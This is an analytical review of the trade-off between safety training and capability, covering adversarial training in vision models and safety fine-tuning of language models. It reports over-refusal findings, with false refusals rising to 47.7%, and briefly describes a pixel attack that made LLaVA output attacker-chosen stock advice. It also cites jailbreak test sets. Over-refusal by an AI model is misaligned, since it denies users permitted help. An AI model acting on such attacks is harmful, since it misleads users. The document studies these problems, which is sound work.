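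Part of the CIFAR-100 figure appears to use a CIFAR-10 accuracy by mistake. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its stand-in. That implies the stand-in scored 95.34%, exactly its accuracy on CIFAR-10. A similar ordinary network, WideResNet-28-10, reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss less than six points. The 14.0-point estimate from exact matches is better, though it is based on ten models.

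Matching the architecture does not fully isolate the effect of adversarial training, although Bunzel writes that it does. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had extra training data, and many of the ordinary scores come from old training recipes, so a like-for-like comparison could well show a larger loss of clean accuracy. The comparison could also overstate the loss, because people who submit to this leaderboard compete on robust accuracy and have little reason to protect clean accuracy.

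The models also date from 2018 to 2024. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, while that of the best ordinary model rose from 87.5% to 91.0%. Newer methods have improved accuracy only slightly. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) weakens the attack on training images that are borderline for the model. With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, its basic method reached 87.54% clean and 51.76% robust accuracy, compared with 87.49% and 50.96% for standard adversarial training. An ordinary network of this design scores about 96% on clean images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, October 2026) still lists the loss of clean accuracy as one of adversarial training's two longstanding problems, along with its demands on computing time and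 memory.

### Altered images as extra training data

Adversarial training can also make a classifier more accurate on ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used a method called AdvProp to do this. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of a large classifier, EfficientNet-B8, from 84.8% to 85.5% without extra training photographs.

AdvProp gives altered images separate normalisation layers, while both kinds of image train all the other parameters. A normalisation layer subtracts the average of the values passing through it and divides by their spread, and during training it computes both from the current batch of images. Altered images produce values with a different average and spread. If they share a layer with ordinary images, the layer ends up with a mixed average and spread that fit neither kind, and the network then uses these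 on ordinary photographs at test time. After training, the developer discards the extra layers.

Xie and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of image need different settings by running ordinary photographs through the layers meant for altered ones. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points in the smallest EfficientNet and by 1.9 points in EfficientNet-B7.

Large networks seem to need the separate layers less. EfficientNet-B7 scored 84.5% with ordinary training, 85.1% when altered and unaltered images shared their normalisation layers, and 85.2% with AdvProp, so most of the gain came from the altered images. Xie and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found only losses because they used weaker networks and stronger attacks, which changed pixels by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, compared with AdvProp's standard limit of 4. But size alone doesn't explain the losses. In four versions of ResNet,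 an older design, sharing the layers lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points even with the milder attack, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8.

AdvProp was designed to improve accuracy, and its reported gains don't include accuracy under attack. With it, EfficientNet-B7 improved on blurred and noisy images, and its accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard. This robustness is useful, but these tests don't involve an attacker searching for the worst possible alteration. AdvProp also uses far more computation than ordinary training, because it has to generate altered images and train on them too. I would count it as a safety technique that proved useful for capability, not as an example of a safer model that also performs better.

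### Training against attacks from the start

*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious attempt. It uses CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions and can then classify pictures by choosing the best-fitting label. Earlier defences fine-tuned OpenAI's finished CLIP on altered images. This team trained its own version, ΔCLIP, on altered images from the beginning. The table compares ΔCLIP with two ordinary models: OpenAI's CLIP, and OpenCLIP, which other researchers trained on a public dataset.

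| Test | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 72.8% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet under attack (4/255) | 0% | not reported | 60.0% |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 77.5% | 46.5% | 46.1% |
| ObjectNet (everyday objects) | 71.7% | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 61.0% | 59.6% | 68.3% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 79.4% | 89.6% | 91.7% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61.4% | 62.3% | 37.8% |

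ΔCLIP's robust accuracy is sixty points higher than that of OpenAI's model, and its clean accuracy is less than two points lower. This is not a controlled test of how robustness affects clean accuracy, because ΔCLIP is also larger and was trained on more than twice as many images, with additional machine-written captions. An ordinary model with the same advantages would probably have scored above 74.8%.

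ΔCLIP's 31-point loss on ImageNet-A is equally hard to interpret. OpenCLIP, which had no adversarial training, scored about the same as ΔCLIP. This suggests that OpenAI's model scored higher because of its private training data, not because it lacked adversarial training. The EuroSAT result is more worrying, because both models without adversarial training beat ΔCLIP by over 20 points.

The earlier defences allow a before-and-after comparison on one model. One of them, TeCoA, fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet pictures altered to fool it, together with their labels. In its milder version, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures rose from 75.5% to 80.1%, so a test on ImageNet alone would show a negative tax of 4.6 points. However, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 32.5% on ImageNet-A and from 77.9% to 50.2% on Stanford Cars. ΔCLIP suggests that the fine-tuning may have fitted the model too closely to ImageNet.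 This is plausible, but separating the effect of the altered pictures from that of the narrow training data would require a copy fine-tuned on unaltered ImageNet pictures.

### How the loss changes with more data

Two groups varied the number of training images and seem to have found opposite patterns. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few images, most clearly on handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as they added images, and eventually the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by less as the number of images grew.

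Both patterns could be parts of one curve. With very few images, an ordinary network performs poorly, and training it to ignore tiny pixel changes helps. With more images, the ordinary network becomes more accurate than the robust one because it learns brittle clues that the robust network can't use. With more still, the robust network may learn enough reliable clues to match it. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min and colleagues with a curve of this shape. Against a weak attacker, the accuracy lost to robust training first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing. Against an attacker strong enough to change the right answer, some loss remains however much data there is.

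On this reading, Tsipras and colleagues saw the start of the curve and Raghunathan and colleagues the end. I think this is the most likely explanation, but the evidence is thin. The two groups used different networks and attacks, and neither traced the whole curve on photographs. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so it is an extrapolation to say that the loss would vanish with unlimited data.

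Robust self-training is one way to get more data. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that it does not reduce accuracy in linear regression, and they tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, using the same network throughout and an attack limit of 8/255.

| Training method | Unlabelled pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
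| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adversarial training alone lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Robust self-training lowered it by 3.4 points compared with the ordinary network, but this understates the loss because the ordinary network wasn't trained on the unlabelled pictures. Compared with ordinary self-training, which did use them, the loss was 4.6 points. The extra data therefore removed nearly half the loss and also made the network more robust. When training used weaker attacks, robust self-training had higher clean accuracy than ordinary training at every training-set size tested.

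The loss also depends on what the attacker may do. In another experiment, the attacker could rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its size. An ordinary network was right on 94.6% of unaltered pictures but only 0.2% under this attack. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained it on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each picture, it was right on 95.0% of unaltered pictures and 73.9% under attack. The training made the network much more robust without reducing its accuracy on unaltered pictures, and it needed no unlabelled pictures. A likely reason is that people photograph things at odd angles and off centre, so the network learns something it also needs for ordinary pictures, whereas worst-case changes to individual pixels hardly ever occur by chance.

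### A ceiling near 90%

Researchers have since used far more data than this. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted formulas that predict the error from the size of the network and the amount of data. With perfectly realistic pictures, one of these is

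$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E ,$$

where $L$ is a measure of error that combines clean and attacked images, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants that they estimated from their training runs. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, and $E$ is the error that remains.

According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for its training budget, and a network less than a third of its size then beat it with the same computation. The study's best model, trained on 500 million pictures, reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for adversarial training in the table above. Its network is also much larger, so the data can't explain the whole improvement, but the result shows that clean and robust accuracy can rise together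 when the developer has enough computation. Adversarial training needs a lot of it, since the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation.

But even with unlimited data and computation, the remaining error $E$ limits robust accuracy to about 90%. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test images, out of 10,000, that their best model got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled these images. Assuming people would correctly label every image the model got right, the three people's average accuracy on all 10,000 images would be 90.46%.

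The human results are weak evidence that the model has the same ceiling as humans, because the three raters came from the team that made the prediction and the attack was aimed at the model rather than at them. The images are more informative. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of them no longer showed the labelled object clearly. In 39% of these, the model and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer, for instance because an attacked picture of a horse now looked like another animal. Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate rises to 96.46%.

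The wide distances that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 images of different classes overstate how far apart the classes are, because some pictures within the attack limit look to people like a different class. Bartoldson and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that attacks during training produce such pictures. A network trained to give these pictures their original labels learns some wrong answers, which could account for part of the lost clean accuracy.

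Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against a different kind of attack that uses visible changes such as overlaid geometric patterns, odd colours and artistic renderings. They measured how often a change made a model misclassify a picture it had previously classified correctly. This rate fell by about 3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and about 13 points for every tenfold increase in model size. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so these simple trends don't separate the two effects.

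Nearly all of these models had ordinary training, so much of their robustness was a by-product of making better classifiers. That robustness doesn't extend to worst-case pixel changes, and OpenAI's CLIP scored zero against them despite training on 400 million pictures. The study also doesn't test the predicted ceiling. In a small trial with one of the patterns, six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every strength, while most of the models tested often became much less accurate even at the mildest.

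### From pixels to words

The eight-point loss can't be assumed to apply to language models. An attack limit of 8/255 on images is precise and usually leaves the right answer unchanged, but text has no equivalent limit. Deleting the word "not" from a safety instruction reverses its meaning, while completely rewriting a dangerous request may leave it just as dangerous. People who attack chatbots also don't have to keep their changes small. Language models therefore have no close equivalent of robust accuracy, and a safer chatbot often has to change its answer to a refusal, whereas a robust classifier has to keep its answer the same.

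The reasons the loss varied are more likely to carry over. The loss was smaller when the developer added data, and it disappeared when the defence taught something that ordinary inputs also required. TeCoA's results are a warning about fine-tuning on narrow data, which is how developers do much of their safety training. They also show that testing a model only on the kind of data used in that training can be misleading.

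For language models that accept pictures, a small alteration does have a clear meaning. LLaVA is a chatbot that combines CLIP's vision with a language model. By changing pixels by at most 4/255, attackers made the ordinary version output a sentence of their choice, such as advice to sell one's stocks, in all 60 attempts. *Double Visual Defense* tests LLaVA with ΔCLIP's vision instead, first without further changes and then with the chatbot itself also trained on altered pictures. The table shows accuracy on questions about images.

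| Version of LLaVA | Unaltered pictures | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With OpenAI's CLIP | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| With ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| With ΔCLIP, then trained against 4/255 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| With ΔCLIP, then trained against 8/255 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

The first two rows have the same problem as before, because ΔCLIP is larger and had more data. The last three rows share the same starting vision model, so they are much closer to a fair test. The model trained against the milder attack lost one point on unaltered pictures and gained about five under that attack. The model trained against the stronger one lost 5.3 points and gained 11.3. The attacked scores come from only 500 questions, so each could easily be off by two points. When the team tried the same training on a LLaVA with OpenAI's ordinary CLIP, the model stopped working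 altogether.

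## Language models before and after safety training

The simplest way to find out how safety training affects a language model's capabilities is to test the same model before and after the training. Researchers have done this since 2022, and the results have ranged from a small gain to the loss of most of a model's reasoning ability.

### The first measurements

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) compared InstructGPT with the original GPT-3. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. But InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing some pretraining text into the RLHF stage removed much of this loss.

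*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on many tests, but that models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin et al., 2024) compared several ways to reduce the loss of ability that RLHF can cause. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the models in that study had lost some ability in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and merging the models from before and after RLHF worked best. For example, if RLHF moved a parameter from 0.2 to 0.4, averaging the two models would set it to 0.3. Bai and colleagues had already shown with their larger models that safety training doesn't always cause such a loss, although the survey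 defines the safety tax as an inevitable one.

### Reasoning models that learned to refuse

Some of the largest capability losses occur in reasoning models. Huang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Tax*, 2025) started from s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-32B-instruct on worked solutions. That training had made the model much better at hard problems but also much more likely to answer dangerous questions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on five passes through 1,000 safety examples, which took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs.

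The researchers tried two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, the same short thought precedes every refusal. In SafeChain, long reasoning written by another model precedes the answer. The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500), and the share of 1,000 dangerous questions that drew a harmful answer.

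| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it cost 31 points of accuracy and left the model worse than Qwen had been before any reasoning training. SafeChain cost 7 points and only halved the harmful answers. (AIME24 has 30 problems, so the ten-point fall there is three problems.)

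Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B. DirectRefusal lowered both scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a trade-off between safety and reasoning, but SafeChain weakened LIMO-32B's reasoning without making the model safer.

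The experiment probably uses harsher safety training than developers do. Huang and colleagues call it a simplified pipeline, and they quote a report in which DeepSeek describes refining R1's reasoning in the same stage as its helpfulness and harmlessness. The experiment instead makes five passes over only safety examples, none of which reward the model for doing mathematics. Huang and colleagues also take a broad view of harm, and one of the harmful questions they print asks what the f-word is in Spanish.

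### Training text unlike the model's own

Huang and colleagues guessed that SafeChain reduced the DeepSeek model's capability so little because its reasoning text may have resembled what the model already produced. A larger DeepSeek model had written that text.

This plausibly happens because fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in an example. The correction is small for a word the model already gave a probability of 0.9 and large for one it gave 0.01, whether or not the word has anything to do with safety. In a refusal written by another model, many of these large corrections concern only style.

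In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B. They had the model rewrite the reasoning and answer of each safety example in its own words, and kept the original wherever the rewrite was too long or commented on the task. They trained one copy of the model on the original examples and another on the rewritten ones. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and 38.3% on three safety tests.

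| Safety examples | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Share of the loss recovered | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

On the larger s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal lowered average reasoning from 68.4% to 47.0%, and rewriting brought it back to 60.1%.

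Unfamiliar text therefore seems to be a major cause of the loss, but rewriting also replaces one fixed thought with many different ones. DirectRefusal is the most repetitive of the three datasets, and R1-ACT puts all its reasoning into the same three steps. These two gained most from rewriting, so repetition may explain part of the loss that Xie and colleagues attribute to unfamiliarity.

Some of the drop in scores may not reflect worse reasoning. After training on the original R1-ACT examples, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score about 10% because most questions have ten options. When a model scores that far below chance, it is usually because it gives no usable answer, for instance by refusing or running out of space.

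Xie and colleagues also found that increasing the number of original training examples from 100 to 600 lowered accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the total at 600 and replaced all the original examples with rewritten ones, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both trends fit the explanation. But the two experiments appear to share a condition, 600 original examples, and accuracy in that condition was 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. If both figures come from the same test, a difference of ten points between single runs may mean little.

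All of these experiments train on safety examples, so they can't show whether equally unfamiliar text on another subject, such as cooking, would do the same damage. It would probably cause much of the same damage, since the mechanism doesn't depend on what the text is about. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found a related effect with harmless data. They fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on tasks that included science and reading questions answered with a single letter or a yes or no. Accuracy on these tasks generally rose, but some of the models then also gave one-character replies to open questions.

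A direct test would be to train s1.1-7B on 1,000 harmless questions with another model's answers, matched to the safety examples in length and variety. If reasoning fell just as far, learning to refuse would not be the cause. Even with rewritten examples, the three models remained 9 to 16 points below their starting scores. The remaining gap could come from the safety content or from imperfect rewriting.

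### Limiting what an update can change

Another approach keeps the safety examples but restricts how they can change the model. A layer of a language model might contain a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 17 million in all. A low-rank update keeps these numbers fixed and adds the product of two thin tables, for instance 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Training changes only the thin tables, which together contain about 131,000 numbers.

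In Xie and colleagues' study, a low-rank update on the rewritten DirectRefusal examples gave the best result, raising safety to 98.7% and average reasoning slightly, to 59.2%. Low-rank training on the original examples did not reduce reasoning either, but safety stayed at exactly 38.3%, so that run may have barely changed the model. The low-rank runs also used a learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) five times lower than the other runs, so the low rank may not fully explain the results.

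Sun and colleagues got a much worse result from low-rank updates. Their alternative removes the part of each safety update that lies along directions that matter for capability. They estimate one direction for helpfulness and one for truthfulness by measuring how small samples of general data would push the parameters. The remaining update corresponds to the right-angled step in Young's geometric model and, to a first approximation, leaves the model's error on those samples unchanged. The relevant directions shift as the model changes, so the method recomputes them every few steps. Null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning.

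The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, which was first fine-tuned on safety examples and then trained on pairs of better and worse answers. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety. IFEval checks whether answers follow exact instructions, such as a word limit, and MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Method | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 56.6% | 15.8% | 67.3% | 71.1% |
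| Ordinary safety training | 99.9% | 59.4% | 43.3% | 69.0% |
| Low-rank updates | 99.9% | 80.8% | 16.8% | 61.2% |
| Averaging with the original model | 83.3% | 36.0% | 62.1% | 70.2% |
| Mixing in general data | 75.7% | 17.6% | 59.2% | 66.7% |
| Projection | 94.5% | 45.8% | 57.7% | 70.0% |

Low-rank updates made the model safest on WildChat but severely damaged its ability to follow instructions. A low rank limits how many directions an update can take, but those directions can still do damage. Averaging and mixing in general data preserved more capability but lost much of the safety. Projection recovered 14 of the 24 points that ordinary training lost on IFEval, but lowered the WildChat score by 14 points. It worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where IFEval fell from 64.3% to 51.9% with ordinary training but only to 64.0% with projection. The WildChat score there was only 2 points lower with projection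 than with ordinary training.

Sun and colleagues' headline figure for Qwen is an average gain of 42.7% with projection, compared with 34.0% without. The figure averages percentage changes over ten tests, and 7.5 of the 8.8 extra points come from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model scored 0.5% on SimpleQA without projection and 3.0% with it. The recovery on IFEval is more meaningful. Fine-tuning took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, 1 hour 49 minutes with ordinary training and over 4 hours when general data was mixed in, so projection replaced part of the loss in test scores with extra computing time.

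Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, alter a safety step only when it conflicts with reasoning. If $g_s$ is the direction that safety training calls for and $g_r$ the direction that reasoning training calls for, the corrected safety direction is

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r .$$

Suppose $g_r$ is $(1, 0)$. A safety direction of $(-0.6, 0.8)$ would undo some reasoning, so the method changes it to $(0, 0.8)$. It leaves $(0.6, 0.8)$ unchanged because that direction also helps reasoning. When $g_r$ is one of its protected directions, the previous method removes the whole overlap, which would turn both into $(0, 0.8)$ and lose the reasoning improvement from the second.

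SAVeR² uses reinforcement learning with what it calls verifiable rewards. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer. The safety reward is closer to marking against a detailed rubric than to verification, because GPT-4o grades whether the reasoning recognises the danger, whether any of the text is harmful, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers safe advice.

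On DeepSeek's distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, average safety rose to 82.7%, 92.8% and 94.3%, while average capability changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points. On the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. Sun, Liu and colleagues say the method effectively eliminates the safety tax. But false refusals rose from 4.7% to 47.7% in one comparison, and to 22.3% when they added harmless requests to the training. The 7-billion-parameter model that lost only 0.7 points of capability appears to be the version with the 47.7% false refusal rate, because the safety scores reported for the two are identical.

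A simpler restriction pulls every parameter back towards its starting value. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with only 30 training prompts. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the model solved one fewer of 200 mathematics problems. Without the restriction, unsafe responses fell only to 13.8%, and the model solved three fewer problems. *SafeEvo* (2026), whose method draws on an analysis of how models refuse, reports losing at most 1.44 points on any of three capability tests.

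### Letting AI agents choose the method

The best method seems to vary by model, so some researchers now have AI agents search for it. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks a model, collects the attacks that work, and has an agent based on GPT-4o try different ways of training against them. The system keeps the safest resulting model that still follows instructions and answers harmless requests about as well as at the start. It then attacks the new model and repeats the process until no candidate meets this requirement.

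The table gives results before and after safety training. X-Teaming is an attack in which AI agents adapt their approach over several turns, and ReSI did not use it in training.

| Model | X-Teaming success | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5% → 17.0% | 83.8% → 86.9% | 85.7% → 84.9% | 94.5% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7% → 37.7% | 87.4% → 88.4% | 87.2% → 86.3% | 95.8% → 93.7% |
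| Safin-1 | 64.8% → 43.4% | 72.2% → 73.7% | 77.1% → 79.4% | 90.1% → 88.3% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% → 27.7% | 71.2% → 66.2% | 73.4% → 70.1% | 86.5% → 84.8% |

The first three models became much safer with little change in capability. Their GPQA gains are too small to count as a negative tax, since Qwen's three-point gain is only six of the test's 198 questions. Ministral lost 5 points on GPQA and 3 on MMLU-Pro. This is probably a real loss, since two other safety methods also lowered its score on every capability test. Ministral was also by far the most vulnerable of the four to WildJailbreak, another set of attacks, so training may have had to change it more. The gate could not have prevented these losses because it checked instruction following and harmless requests but not science or general knowledge.

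In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, tried it for about half an hour on one GPU, and started again. The best methods reduced all ten failures. On seven of them, they beat the ideas of experienced human researchers, though the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

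This project also had a gate, which rejected a method if a capability score fell by clearly more than chance would explain. MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten winning methods, and grade-school mathematics scores did so for seven. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, with only 200 to 300 questions per test, the gate could detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points.

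Any one of those falls could be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain all ten. If each result were independent and equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand tries. The results aren't fully independent, because they share test questions and some share a model, but a real loss is still the most likely explanation. Searching for the safest method that passes a gate may also favour methods that lose as much capability as the gate allows.

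About three quarters of the agents' methods trained the model on its own outputs, partly because the rules forbade copying from a stronger model. One agent's literature note describes two recent works in which a model forgot far less when trained on its own outputs than on outside text. These findings support Xie and colleagues' explanation and suggest that it applies beyond safety training.

### Losses that accuracy does not register

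A model can keep its accuracy and still become less useful, for example if its calibration worsens. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model raises its confidence in every answer from 70% to 95%, its accuracy stays the same, but users can no longer tell which answers to check. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that, on a set of MMLU questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 after it.

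Answers can also become less varied. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that RLHF made models' outputs much less diverse than ordinary fine-tuning did, although it helped the models cope with unfamiliar inputs. A test that takes one answer per question doesn't measure this loss. The loss matters to someone who wants ten story ideas or has a model attempt a hard problem many times in the hope that one attempt succeeds. In both studies the training covered much more than safety, so neither shows how much of the loss comes from learning to refuse.

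Capability tests rarely trigger safety behaviour, so *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares answers from aligned and unaligned versions of a model side by side. An AI judge picks the better answer and gives a reason, such as more complete and practical information. This can reveal vague or preachy answers that a count of refusals would miss. The study covers several languages because the loss in answer quality may differ from that in English.

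### When the choice of test decides the result

When test scores are averaged, a large gain on one test can hide losses on others. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports scores on five capability tests for four small models after safety fine-tuning. The five-test average rises for every model, by 0.7 to 3.1 points. The rise comes mostly from TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common misconceptions, on which the models gained 9 to 14 points. TruthfulQA rewards caution as well as knowledge, so it could equally count as a safety test. Without it, the average falls for three of the four models, by 0.3 to 1.4 points.

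Safety scores can vary even more. In Xie and colleagues' study, a model trained on the original R1-ACT examples scored 98.4% on three safety tests, the same as one trained on STAR-1. On BeaverTails, which has different questions and a different grader, the R1-ACT model gave harmful answers 40.0% of the time and the STAR-1 model 17.1%. R1-ACT training, which lowered reasoning by 37 points, produced nearly complete safety on the first three tests but reduced harmful answers on BeaverTails only from 55.1% to 40.0%.

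Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured how fine-tuning affected safety, using 1,840 unsafe questions from several benchmarks. One grader checked the replies for harmful content, and another checked whether the model had complied. The measured effect on safety could change with both the benchmark and the grader. The harmful-content grader marked many meaningless one-letter replies as unsafe, so a loss of capability looked like a loss of safety.

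A model can also appear safer than it is if missing answers are counted as safe. Latif and colleagues found that VibeThinker-3B produced a final answer to only 64% of the questions in one safety test, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the figure to 11.7%, although failing to finish is not the same as refusing. The team also ran one test twice on the same models with matching settings. A model trained with a standard reinforcement learning method was 3 points less safe than the original in the first run and 5.5 points safer in the second.

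### What the extra training hides

SAVeR² trains on mathematics and code along with safety, so a before-and-after comparison can hide a loss of capability caused by the safety data. When Sun, Liu and colleagues removed the general data, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 3.6 points lower on a coding test. The full method's nearly unchanged average may therefore combine a loss from the safety examples with a gain from the others. Their derivation compares each step with training on the reasoning data alone, which is the right baseline for this question, but their main results compare the finished model with the starting model.

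The safety gain may not all come from the safety examples either. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models without safety examples, and harmful answers generally became more common in the first passes through the data, then less common. By the end, their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer than at the start. A comparison that gave both copies the same general data and equal compute would isolate the effect of the safety examples.

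## Training comparisons in which the safer model also did better

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) compares two copies of a model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. One copy did all its reinforcement learning on a standard mix of data. For the other, the researchers replaced 5% of that mix with conversations in which the model earned reward for honesty, caution and similar traits. The second copy did better on most safety tests and also scored higher in science, mathematics and programming.

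### The beneficial-trait experiment

The team had a language model write the conversations. They gave it one of 15 traits and one of 12 domains at a time and asked for realistic situations in which neither generic helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be a good answer. The traits include truthfulness, openness about uncertainty, and corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown. In one engineering scenario, about a risky firmware update, a good answer proceeds in stages. Each conversation came with its own criteria for good and bad answers.

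On new conversations of the same kind, covering seven of the traits, the trait-trained copy scored 0.607 on average and the ordinary one scored 0.406. The more important results come from 53 other tests of alignment, safety and health advice. The trait-trained copy did better on 44, and the average gain was 9.1 points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. Sixteen of the tests used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The trait-trained copy did better on 14 of these, but by a smaller average of 3.6 points.

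Jagadeesh and colleagues trained further copies to find out what caused the improvement:

- One copy's trait data contained no health or science conversations. It still improved on health tests.
- Another copy's trait data contained only health conversations. It did better than the ordinary copy on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of deception and of cheating at programming.
- A third copy trained on the full set of conversations but earned reward only for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas the trait-trained copy improved significantly on seven.

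The third copy shows that the safety gains came from what the team rewarded, since the conversations alone did not produce them.

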